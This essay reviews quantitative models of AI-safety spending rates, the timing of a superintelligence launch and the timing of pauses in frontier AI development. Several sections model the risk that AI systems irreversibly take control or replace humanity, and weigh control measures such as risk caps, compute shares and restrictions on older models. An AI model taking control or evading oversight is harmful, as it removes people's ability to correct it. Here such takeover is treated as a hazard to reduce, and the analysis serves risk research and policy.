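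Saving is better in a few cases, even when AGI is expected soon. Cook and Corlouer give an example with a median AGI date of 2030, a 0.1% chance of success if AGI arrived immediately, and a discount rate of 0.5% instead of 2%. Research can also largely replace influence in this example, so the rising price of influence matters less. The funder bets on AGI coming late, because only a late arrival leaves time to reach the steep part of the curve. Even with a median date of 2050, a funder should bet on AGI coming early and spend fast if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence is quickly getting more expensive.

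### How far to trust the rates

Cook estimated the model's roughly 40 inputs himself. He says he thought about each one for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer. After publication, he ran the model with nearly all of the inputs uncertain. The best fixed spending rate was then 4–6% a year, or about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards if the rate could change once. He used few samples and calls the results preliminary. These rates are still above 3%, but a funder who takes the uncertainty in the inputs seriously has much less reason to spend 20% or 30% a year.

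The assumed growth of 20% a year soon looked too high. It was based on growth in the money committed to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Cook and Corlouer put the total at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, weeks after they published. Without his fortune, the total had grown by about 6% a year since 2015. Slower growth lowers the best spending rate in the model, but Cook and Corlouer found that this rate was still higher than what funders were spending. The main model also leaves out the risk, illustrated by the bankruptcy, that saved money will disappear before anyone uses it.

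Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, found much lower rates with a simpler model. In the model, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. If the median date for AGI is 2050, spending peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is only ten years away, donors spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI has not arrived. If it is 100 years away, they spend nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year.

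The rates are low partly because Dickens's model gives value to any money left over after AGI. A commenter, William Kiely, objected that a safe AGI would make the future so valuable that leftover money would hardly matter, so donors should maximise the chance of a safe AGI. In Dickens's model, donors accept a slightly higher risk of extinction in exchange for more money afterwards. Dickens replied that an earlier version had worked as Kiely wanted and led to much higher spending, in some cases to spending everything at once. He changed it because he thought a model in which money has no other use favours fast spending too easily. Kiely's objection seems right if the question is how fast to spend money already set aside for AI safety.

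The models also differ in their assumptions about diminishing returns. Dickens assumes that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly, so they lose nothing by saving for years and then spending a large sum. This probably lowers his rates further. He mainly wanted to know whether donors should spend faster if AGI is closer, and in both models they usually should.

Both models also assume that a single funder controls all the money. Suppose the best combined spending rate is 10% a year, but a funder with a tenth of the money expects the others to spend 3%. To bring the total up to 10%, this funder would have to spend 73% of its own money in the first year. The others might then spend less, because the most urgent projects would already have funding. A commenter who had modelled the problem as a game between funders said that this difference in approach partly explained why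 he had reached different conclusions. Cook replied that funders of AI risk work share a goal and can reasonably be treated as one actor. That is more plausible if they coordinate. A small fund cannot simply copy the rates in the table.

Another commenter suspected that much faster spending would do harm, perhaps by giving the movement a reputation for extravagance, and wondered whether funders were already paying for every worthwhile project. In the model, there is always another project to fund, though it is slightly worse than the last. If good projects run out, a fund should first pay to create more of them, as Ord advised in 2014.

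Cook and Corlouer consider the model's greatest weakness to be that it barely represents research funded by others. Leaving this research out makes no difference if there is little of it, but the fund's schedule hardly matters if there is a great deal. The model also assumes that the fund's spending does not affect when AGI arrives, which rules out paying for a delay.

Cook and Corlouer's second model gives results closer to Ord's. In it, funders build up skills, trust and money, which they can spend on direct work that soon goes out of date. They should spend at most about 3% of this stock a year if the median date is 2040 or 2050, and between 5% and 10% if it is 2030. Much of the difference between a high and a low rate therefore comes from what counts as spending, since a grant to train researchers is spending in the main model but closer to saving in the second.

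### Does work on early AI achieve more?

As of 2026, the debate is mostly about leverage, or how much good a given effort would do if AI arrived at a particular time. Many people think effort has more leverage if AI arrives early, because fewer people will have prepared and the danger will be greater. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions this by comparing scenarios in which AI systems can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

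The research note also considers how good the future would be if people kept control of AI, which Cotton-Barratt left out. Its two contributors estimate that this value is 29% or 54% higher in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. They expect faster change in the 2027 scenario and a greater danger that a handful of people seize power. They also rate the 2045 scenario below the 2035 one, because they think an authoritarian government is more likely to lead in AI by then. Lowering the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

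Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers can probably manage this because they can start work at once, but that funders probably can't. If AI research is fully automated within two years, there won't be time to train enough people or start enough projects to spend tens of billions of dollars well. By 2035, a fund that grows by 10–25% a year will be two to six times as large, and it may be able to pay for AI systems to do safety research. Forethought therefore advises funders to concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. It tentatively suggests 2045 for people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover.

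The contributors admit that if they had made their estimates on a different day, the 2027 scenario could easily have come out best. The argument about funders does not depend on those estimates, and it points to a gap in Cook and Corlouer's model, which assumes that a dollar buys research on the same terms every year. If the number of good projects is growing, a fund should start spending more slowly than their table suggests and speed up later. But if the fund can pay for that growth itself, it has a reason to spend early on training and new organisations.

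In *Broad Timelines*, Ord agrees that governments and the public should prepare more for early AI. He is less sure about people who already work on AI safety, because they may have gone from hedging against early AI to betting on it. He thinks they undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as starting a research field or writing a book. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he sees a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the project keeps 80% of its value. He guesses that when a project that takes 5 to 10 years to have an effect would otherwise be someone's best option, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for early AI and for how few people are doing direct work now.

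A reader of the essay replied that most people should still focus on early AI. He gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and about 50% within five. He also thinks work aimed at early AI usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at later AI transfers less well. Ord accepted in an interview recorded in July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), that work on early AI is more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio.

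Much of this disagreement is about probabilities. If there is a one in five chance that AI comes within five years, work that helps only in that case needs more than four times the leverage of work that helps only later to be the better choice. With even odds, any advantage in leverage is enough. On the logarithmic model, if today's work is equally relevant to both cases, Ord's odds would justify a quarter as much total effort for AI within five years as for AI after that. The total for later AI includes all the work that people will do in the meantime, so early AI could deserve well over a fifth of this year's spending. It is hard to tell whether it already gets that much, because nobody has a full account of what the field is working on.

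## How long to delay superintelligence

Unlike most of the cases so far, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work, could be both a danger and a way to prevent other dangers. A launch that went wrong could kill everyone, while one that went well could help prevent pandemics, nuclear war and other catastrophes. Launching later gives researchers more time to make the system safe, but leaves the world exposed to the other dangers for longer.

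### The best level of launch risk

Let m be the background hazard, the chance per year of a catastrophe from anything other than the launch. Let p be the launch risk, the probability that a launch would end in catastrophe. It starts at p₀, and safety work lowers it at a rate of g a year. If a successful launch ends the other dangers for good, launching after t years succeeds with probability

e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−gt))

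The first factor is the chance that no other catastrophe comes first, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting another year costs about m × (1 − p), because another catastrophe may destroy a future that would have gone well. It gains about g × p, the fall in launch risk. Waiting is worthwhile until the two are equal, which happens when

p = m / (m + g)

Binder set out this condition in 2021, in a model that Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes as minimalist.

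Suppose the launch risk is 50% today and falls at 10% a year. If the background hazard is 1% a year, the target launch risk is 0.01/0.11, or 9%, and reaching it takes 17 years. The overall chance of success is then 77%, compared with 50% for an immediate launch. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the target is 1%, the wait is 39 years, and the overall chance of success is 95%.

Small errors in the launch date make little difference. At a background hazard of 1%, launching after 10 years succeeds in 74% of cases and launching after 25 years in 75%, so missing the best date by seven or eight years lowers the success rate by two or three percentage points.

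If safety work makes no progress, the formula implies that launching immediately is best at any risk below 100%. A constant background hazard makes a catastrophe certain in the end, so even a launch that will very probably fail is better than never launching. This does not hold if the other dangers will fade by themselves. In the earlier example, where the hazard declines by 2% of its value each year, the total risk is 39%, so never launching is safer than a launch with a 50% chance of failure.

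### An operation for a fatal condition

Bostrom, a philosopher who studies existential risk, asks which launch date for superintelligence would give people now alive the longest life expectancy. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will die unless medicine improves enormously.

He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence that cured ageing might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

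(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means when x is below 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33%.

The 97% comes from comparing launching now with never launching, so it leaves out the option of launching later at a lower risk. When a commenter described it as the acceptable risk under the model, Bostrom replied that this could be highly misleading.

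His next model allows a delay. Let m₀ be the death rate before the launch (1/40 a year), m₁ the death rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which launch risk falls. A yearly fall of 10% corresponds to an r of 0.105. His solution implies launching when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

This is Binder's condition, with the ordinary death rate as the background hazard and a small correction for deaths after the launch. The table shows the target from this formula and the best delay for different starting risks.

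| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when risk is | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | now | now | now | now | now |
| 1% | 69% | now | now | now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

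The 31 years corrects a misprint: the paper has 14.3 years there, but its own formula gives 31.4.

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. At a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is zero when risk falls by 1% a year, 9.4 years when it falls by 10%, and 1.7 years when it falls by 90%. If progress is slow, a year of waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths during that year. If progress is fast, people should wait for a much lower risk, but they reach it quickly.

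The model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends launching once the risk has fallen to a certain level, rather than after a fixed number of years, so the remaining delay shrinks each year as long as safety work continues. This addresses a commenter's worry that people could repeat the calculation every year, get the same delay each time, and never launch.

A more serious weakness is the constant death rate of 2.5% a year. Bostrom himself puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now, but a constant rate puts far too many of their deaths in the first few years. Replacing 2.5% with 0.8%, and keeping the yearly fall in launch risk at 10%, lowers the target from 19% to 6%. The wait from a starting risk of 50% doubles to nearly 20 years, and the wait from 20% rises from eight months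 to nearly 11 years. These waits are somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. But the launch times in his table are probably still too early, even if only the interests of people now alive count.

### Discounting, quality of life and age

Bostrom then discounts future years of life. At a discount rate of 3%, each year of life counts 3% less than the year before it. This makes centuries of extra life less valuable compared with the next few decades, so people should wait for a safer launch. The formula adds the discount rate to m₀ + r.

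If life after a successful launch is also better, people have a reason to hurry. The table shows the results for a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Launch when risk is | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, same quality of life | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 15% | 11.3 years |
| 3%, life twice as good | 25% | 6.7 years |
| 3%, life ten times as good | 32% | 4.1 years |
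| 3%, life twice as good, extra years worth less and less | 21% | 8.4 years |

The better life would be after superintelligence, the shorter the delay should be, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people should wait until the risk had fallen to 34%, because dying in a failed launch would mean missing all of it. If life afterwards would be much better, a higher discount rate also shortens the delay, since impatient people want the improvement sooner. With life twice as good, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% reduces the delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

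The last row reflects caution about gambling with one's life. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. People who would refuse value the first extra decades more than later ones.

Discounting has its largest effect when safety progress is slow. If launch risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, people who don't discount the future should launch at once, but those with a discount rate of 3% should wait 29 years.

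The best date also differs greatly between people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so they would lose almost nothing by waiting until middle age. For someone with a 10% chance of dying each year, the formula gives a target of 48%, so a starting risk of 50% justifies a wait of only about four months. Bostrom adds that poor or miserable people have less to lose from a failed launch. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore set an earlier date.

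### What people want besides longer lives

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that most people care about many things besides their own well-being. He thinks the average person would refuse a 1,000-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. That is a guess, and seriously ill people might answer differently. But if he is right, a policy based on life expectancy would override people's wishes for their own supposed good.

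Jan Kulveit made a similar objection in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that people now alive want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that these wishes should count even if only existing people matter. Bostrom discusses love for one's family, but he expects its effects on timing to roughly cancel out, since grandparents may accept a later date for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may accept an earlier one to save their parents. The wish that humanity should continue doesn't cancel out, because nobody wants the opposite nearly as strongly.

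Haggstrom also thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches a superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. In his reply to Kulveit, Bostrom said that one can study how a choice would affect different people without settling who should make it. He is right, but the best launch dates for a frail 85-year-old and a healthy 20-year-old may be decades apart. The date that is best on average could therefore be badly wrong for many people, and it is harder to justify if none of them had a say.

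Another commenter compared two scenarios. In the first, launching superintelligence has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of letting everyone live 1,400 years. In the second, someone kills 97% of people for certain, and the rest live 1,400 years. Life expectancy is the same in both, and the second guarantees survivors who could have descendants, yet almost everyone would find it monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that the second scenario treats people very unequally. The comparison still shows that average life expectancy leaves out much that matters morally.

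The calculation also assumes that everyone would get the treatments. If only 10% of people did, and the others kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the 97% threshold would fall to 77%. If only 1% did, the threshold would be 25%. Some commenters feared that whoever controlled the AI could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The model has no outcome worse than death, so it can't account for that risk. Including it would increase the expected harm from a failed launch and justify a longer delay.

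### Counting future generations

Bostrom counts only people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts future generations, and he left that analysis for later work. He told commenters that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct all things considered. He wanted to find out what it implies because it may be part of a more plausible view.

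If future generations count and the future could be very long, the main aim is for humanity to survive. A death from old age while waiting for a launch is still a loss, but a tiny one compared with the loss of every later generation. The background hazard m is then the yearly chance of extinction, or of some equally permanent disaster, from causes other than the launch, which is much lower than the ordinary death rate. The table starts from a launch risk of 50% that falls at 10% a year.

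| What the background hazard includes | Hazard per year | Launch when risk is | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deaths, in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |
| Extinction, first example above | 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| Extinction, second example above | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| Natural causes and nuclear war | 0.0011% | 0.01% | 84 years |
| Natural causes only | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 107 years |

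The fourth row uses the estimates in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*. The last row uses one in 870,000 a year, an upper limit on natural extinction risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner quote. Both rows omit engineered pandemics, which could be a much larger danger. Each tenfold reduction in the background hazard adds about 23 years to the delay.

The longest delays are the least reliable because they depend on safety research progressing at the same rate for a century. It is also hard to see how anyone could confirm that the launch risk had fallen to 0.01%. If the launch risk stopped falling at 1%, waiting longer would only add background risk.

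The estimates in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* favour a later launch, but the article closes by recommending measures that would help whenever AI arrives. These include work on AI safety and governance, and differential technological development, the practice of developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Protection against pandemics, for example, saves lives directly and, by lowering m, makes it safer to wait for a better launch.

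Even a little concern for future generations makes the best delay considerably longer. A commenter reran the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those who might live later. With a launch risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay for people now alive is eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years, which lowers the launch risk to about 6%, compared with 19% after eight months. All of the commenter's new delays are at least four years, and many are between 10 and 20.

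This makes it less important to know exactly how much people care about the distant future, which the commenters disagreed about. One cited falling birth rates and weak climate policy as signs that people care little, and quoted a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Another replied that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died. Bostrom thinks governments behave more as if only living citizens mattered than as if all possible people counted equally. That may well be true, but a person who gives up a tenth of a very long life is still far from counting everyone equally.

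### If AI systems replaced humanity

The long delays in the table also depend on the assumption that a failed launch would destroy everything of value. An asteroid that killed everyone might do that, but AI systems that replaced humanity could build their own civilisation. Utilitarians, who count the welfare of all beings equally, need a reason to think this civilisation would contain less welfare than a human one, such as that the systems would not be conscious or would cause a great deal of suffering. Without such a reason, the argument for delay seems to depend on a preference for the human species, which is not a utilitarian premise.

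The model can include this objection. Let v be the expected value of a future run by AI systems, as a fraction of the value of one in which humanity survives. A failed launch loses 1 − v of the value, so the target risk becomes m/(m + g) divided by 1 − v. If m is 0.1%, g is 10% and the launch risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 39 years for v = 0, 32 years for v = 0.5 and 16 years for v = 0.9. An immediate launch is best only if v is at least 0.98.

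A utilitarian who had no idea which civilisation would be better might set v at 1 and see no reason to wait. But we know that people are conscious and that they care about one another, at least to some extent, and we don't know either of these things about future AI systems. That seems enough to put v well below 98%, though it does not prove that v is close to zero. People may also want humanity to continue, and they can defend that wish without being utilitarians. Anyone who counts only people now alive already has a strong reason not to want AI systems to kill those people.

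### Faster progress in everything

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress typically lowers the long-run risk of an existential catastrophe or leaves it unchanged. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, so faster progress means fewer years at each level of danger. Suppose humanity would spend 50 years at a hazard of 0.2% a year and another 50 at 1% before reaching safety. The cumulative hazard is 0.6, which gives a total risk of 45%. At double the speed, each stage lasts 25 years and the total risk falls to 26%, even though the more dangerous stage begins sooner.

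The simplest model assumes that safety eventually arrives. A second model explains why it might, even if every new technology adds to the danger. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard first rises and then falls. If the value of extra consumption declines fast enough, the hazard falls quickly enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely.

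Both arguments require that the hazard eventually fall towards zero and that progress speed up evenly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while the dangerous technologies accelerate, and the chance of long-run survival falls from a positive number to zero. Good policy can prevent this if it responds to the new dangers in time. The danger must also be a state risk, which builds up over time, because going faster has an ambiguous effect on step risk.

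These conditions matter for superintelligence because launching it sooner is not the same as speeding up progress evenly. In the earlier example, a launch risk of 50%, safety progress of 10% a year and a background hazard of 0.1% gave a 95% chance of success after 39 years. If safety progress doubles to 20% a year and the background hazard stays the same, the best delay falls to 23 years and the chance of success rises to 97%. If developers launch after 23 years without the faster safety progress, the chance is only 93%. If the faster progress also doubles the background hazard, because new technologies are dangerous to develop, the best delay is about 20 years and the chance of success is still 95%.

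## A limited pause in AI development: early or late

The best delays in the previous section last years or decades, assuming that nobody else launches a superintelligence in the meantime. A country that slows only its own AI companies has much less time, because companies abroad keep working. If it can delay development by about a year before a rival catches up, it has to choose at what stage of development to use that year.

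### The proposals of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads the leading AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the improvement of AI models, but not halting it, so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even one or two extra years before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

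The most detailed plan comes from a group that forecasts AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, gives the American government four options:

- Stop companies from improving their most capable models for a time, for instance by making them use all their compute to serve customers.
- Reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research with published results, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
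- Let AI systems help with AI research only if they finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Cap the existential risk that each company may cause, for example at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

The group considers the last option the best if assessors do it well, and also the hardest to carry out.

It gives the example of a period it calls takeoff, which begins with an AI that fully automates coding and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In this example, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. A cap on risk could lower this to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The American lead is only four to eight months, but the group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress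 comes from copying American models and methods.

The AI Futures Project would prefer most of the delay to come late in takeoff, when moving too fast is most dangerous and more capable AI systems can make better use of the time. This seems plausible, but it doesn't account for what happens before the pause or the danger that remains during it.

### Compute, safety knowledge and hazard

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan turns the example into a model for calculating the timing of a pause. At full speed, a laboratory uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% for research that makes models more capable and 5% for safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months.

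Capability, F, goes from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. It rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(compute used for capability research)

where φ grows tenfold during takeoff because better models do research faster. Compute grows eightfold in the same 18 months, so research is 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The first half of the rise in capability takes 15 months and the second half takes three.

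Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. If s is the share of compute it receives,

dS/dt = 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05))

When safety research gets its usual 5% of compute, the expression in brackets equals 1. Half of this learning needs no extra compute, because it comes from studying models the laboratory already runs. The other half has diminishing returns, so moving all compute into safety research, a 20-fold increase, speeds up learning only 2.7 times.

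The hazard rate is

λ = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

The first term is the state hazard of running a model of capability F, and the second is the step hazard of developing a stronger one. A pause stops the step hazard but not the state hazard. Knowledge, S, reduces both, and adding 0.69 to it halves all later hazard. At full speed, three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months, during the second half of the rise in capability.

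### What a year of safety research achieves

A 75% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Suppose the laboratory pauses for 12 months at the start of takeoff, continues safety research at its usual pace, and then follows its original schedule a year late. The pause adds 12 × 0.086, or 1.03, to S, which multiplies all later hazard by 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. Running the existing models for another year adds only 0.018, because they are not yet very dangerous. The total hazard is therefore 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% risk.

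Gan chose the figure of 0.086 to make the calculation match the AI Futures Project's estimate, so the 40% is not a finding. That estimate was for a cap on risk, which would also push companies towards safer designs. Gan assumed that it applies to a one-year pause as well.

With productivity fixed in this way, the same formulas give the effect of other uses of the year.

| Use of compute during the pause | Speed of safety learning | Risk |
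|---|---|---|
| All for customers | 0.5 times the usual | 57% |
| Usual amount for safety research | 1 | 40% |
| Capability research compute moved to safety | 2.2 | 15% |
| All for safety research | 2.7 | 9% |

A pause in which all compute serves customers is the simplest to enforce, but it wastes much of the year.

The laboratory must also limit the compute it uses for development when the pause ends. As in the earlier example of a project that starts a year late, an eighth of its compute is then enough to follow the original schedule. If it returned to using half, it would make up more than half of the delay, and safety research would lose much of the time gained. In a simulation of this kind, moving the compute to safety leaves a risk of 20% instead of 15%.

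The results depend heavily on how productive safety research is. If the risk at full speed is still 75% but each month of research produces half as much knowledge, the pause that reduced the risk to 15% now reduces it only to 38%. At a quarter of the original productivity, it reduces the risk only to 56%. Doubling the length of the pause makes up for halving the productivity.

Much of the disagreement about whether a pause of a year or two is enough seems to be about this number. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years. In Gan's model, a two-year pause leaves a risk of 3% at the fitted productivity and 39% if productivity is a quarter of that.

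### Pausing at the start or near the end

Now let the laboratory pause at any point in takeoff, with its capability research compute moved to safety. Let B be the cumulative hazard before the pause, w the state hazard per month when the pause begins, A the cumulative hazard that would still lie ahead without a pause, and m the knowledge gained per month. After a 12-month pause, the cumulative hazard for the whole of takeoff is

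B + w × (1 − e^(−12m))/m + A × e^(−12m)

The middle term is less than 12 × w because the hazard falls during the pause as researchers learn. With m at 0.186, the formula gives the following results.

| Pause begins | Hazard before | Hazard during | Hazard after | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 15% |
| Month 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 25% |
| Month 15 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 50% |
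| Month 17 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 81% |

Without a pause, the risk is 75%. A late pause makes only the rest of takeoff safer, and it keeps a dangerous model running for a year. A pause that starts in month 16.7 or later does more harm than good. This is the trade-off in Binder's condition, between the safety gained by waiting and the danger of waiting.

Better safety research cannot make up for the hazard before the pause. Even if researchers removed all danger the moment a pause began in month 15, the risk would be 29%, nearly twice as high as with an ordinary pause at the start. If instead the laboratory eliminated the hazard during the year-long pause by switching off its newest model, the risk would be 36%.

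A government that plans a late pause also has to time it well. Pausing ten months in, instead of at the start, raises the risk by about ten percentage points, but delaying the pause from month 15 to month 17 raises it by 31 and makes pausing worse than not pausing at all. The AI Futures Project itself warns that by the time everyone agrees that AI has automated coding, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones. The government may also have changed its mind about pausing by then.

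### When waiting is better

These figures depend on two assumptions that favour an early pause: that safety research is equally productive throughout takeoff, and that knowledge gained on early models protects fully against later ones.

Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence also has a multiphase model, in which a later pause can be worth more. According to Gan, this is because stronger models can make safety research more productive. AI systems might do most of the research by then, but that would not remove the need for a pause, because, as *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out, the amount of time they had would still matter.

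Gan gives an exact condition for preferring the later of two dates. Waiting lowers the risk if

extra protection after the later date > protection lost between the two dates + extra hazard during the pause

If productivity is constant and knowledge keeps its full value, the left side is zero, so waiting never helps. If productivity triples during takeoff and knowledge loses half its value between F = 0 and F = 1, a pause halfway up the capability scale provides about 2.4 times (√3 × √2) as much useful knowledge at every later level as a pause at the start. The table shows whether such changes are enough to justify waiting.

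| Productivity at the end of takeoff | Knowledge that keeps its value | Best month to begin | Risk if the pause begins at once | Risk with the best date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Only the combination of the two makes a noticeable difference, of three percentage points. Even then, the best date is about halfway through the 18 months, long before the final rush.

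A tripling of productivity is not enough by itself to favor a late year-long pause, because a year of research at the start removes 89% of the later hazard and leaves little for better research to remove. A shorter pause leaves far more. By the same formulas, if productivity triples, a one-month pause does somewhat more good a year into takeoff than at the start. The case for acting late is therefore stronger for a government that can stop its companies for only a few weeks.

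The speed of takeoff also affects how much waiting helps. In a 36-month takeoff where productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, the best time to pause is month 26, and waiting until then lowers the risk by six percentage points instead of three. Waiting also looks better if the danger continues after takeoff, because knowledge gained late then reduces the risk over a long period that the main model leaves out.

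Gan's result also assumes that 25% of the hazard during takeoff comes in the first half of the rise in capability. If only 5% did, the risk before a pause at the midpoint would be 7%, and a very productive late pause could beat an early one. Someone who thinks that almost all the danger comes from the last and most capable systems therefore has a good reason to disagree with the result.

### Rules that delay early or late

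A government may not be able to choose an exact date, but each of the AI Futures Project's options causes most of its delay at a different stage. Gan sets each rule to cause a year of delay, chooses the best date for each pause, and calculates how many percentage points each rule takes off the 75% risk. A negative number means the rule raises the risk.

| Rule | Main version | Safety research a quarter as productive | Productivity triples | Productivity grows with compute |
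|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, all compute for customers | 12 | 6 | 13 | 17 |
| Pause, research compute moved to safety | 55 | 21 | 55 | 68 |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 59 | 15 | 63 | 71 |
| Only older models for AI research | 7 | −12 | 19 | 36 |
| Cap on monthly risk | 11 | −25 | 65 | 74 |

The last two rules slow development mainly near the end, because the rule on older models has its largest effect when the newest models are improving fastest, and the cap takes effect only once the hazard is high. Both keep the laboratory at dangerous levels of capability for longer, which helps only if it learns enough at those levels. The cap is the best rule when safety research improves greatly and the worst when research is weak. The minimum shares and the pause with safety research lower the risk in every column.

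That makes them the safer choice for a government that doesn't know how productive safety research is. But the comparison is somewhat biased against the cap, because the simulated laboratory meets it only by slowing down and moving compute to safety. The AI Futures Project expects companies to also withdraw misaligned models, use designs that are easier to monitor, and improve their internal controls.

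Delaying late looks worse when there is a rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind, gets four fifths of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, and keeps developing at full speed. The cap and the rule on older models lower the risk from the leader's systems but raise the risk to the world, because the second country can catch up when AI is already very capable. Minimum shares spread the delay more evenly.

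Some safety research can be done without delaying any advance in capability, by using extra compute taken from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* finds that this can lower the risk from 75% to 51% if customers give up the equivalent of about 2.1 months of services at their average level during the takeoff. Here too, safety should get more compute relative to customers early on, because early knowledge protects against more of the hazard and customers gain more from compute once the models are better.

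### Learning first, then following the schedule

A government might promise both to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay no advance by more than a year. Gan uses a ceiling of 0.0492 a month for three companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times this ceiling, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. If all compute goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. Takeoff can last at most 30 months, so no plan can keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as in the main version.

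In Gan's solution, the laboratory first puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months. It then follows the original schedule a year late, with an eighth of its compute in capability research and the rest in safety. The laboratory keeps both promises if the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. The risk is 8% at that minimum and 2% at the fitted value. The usual comparison of this 8% with the 75% risk from full-speed development slightly understates the benefit, because full-speed development would also be more dangerous if safety research were less productive.

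The loss falls on customers, who get nothing for 30 months. Over five years, they miss out on 13% of the value of the services they would have received.

| Plan | Productivity needed | Risk at the fitted productivity | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then all spare compute for safety | 0.69 | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| Learn for 12 months, then usual 5% for safety | 1.08 | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |
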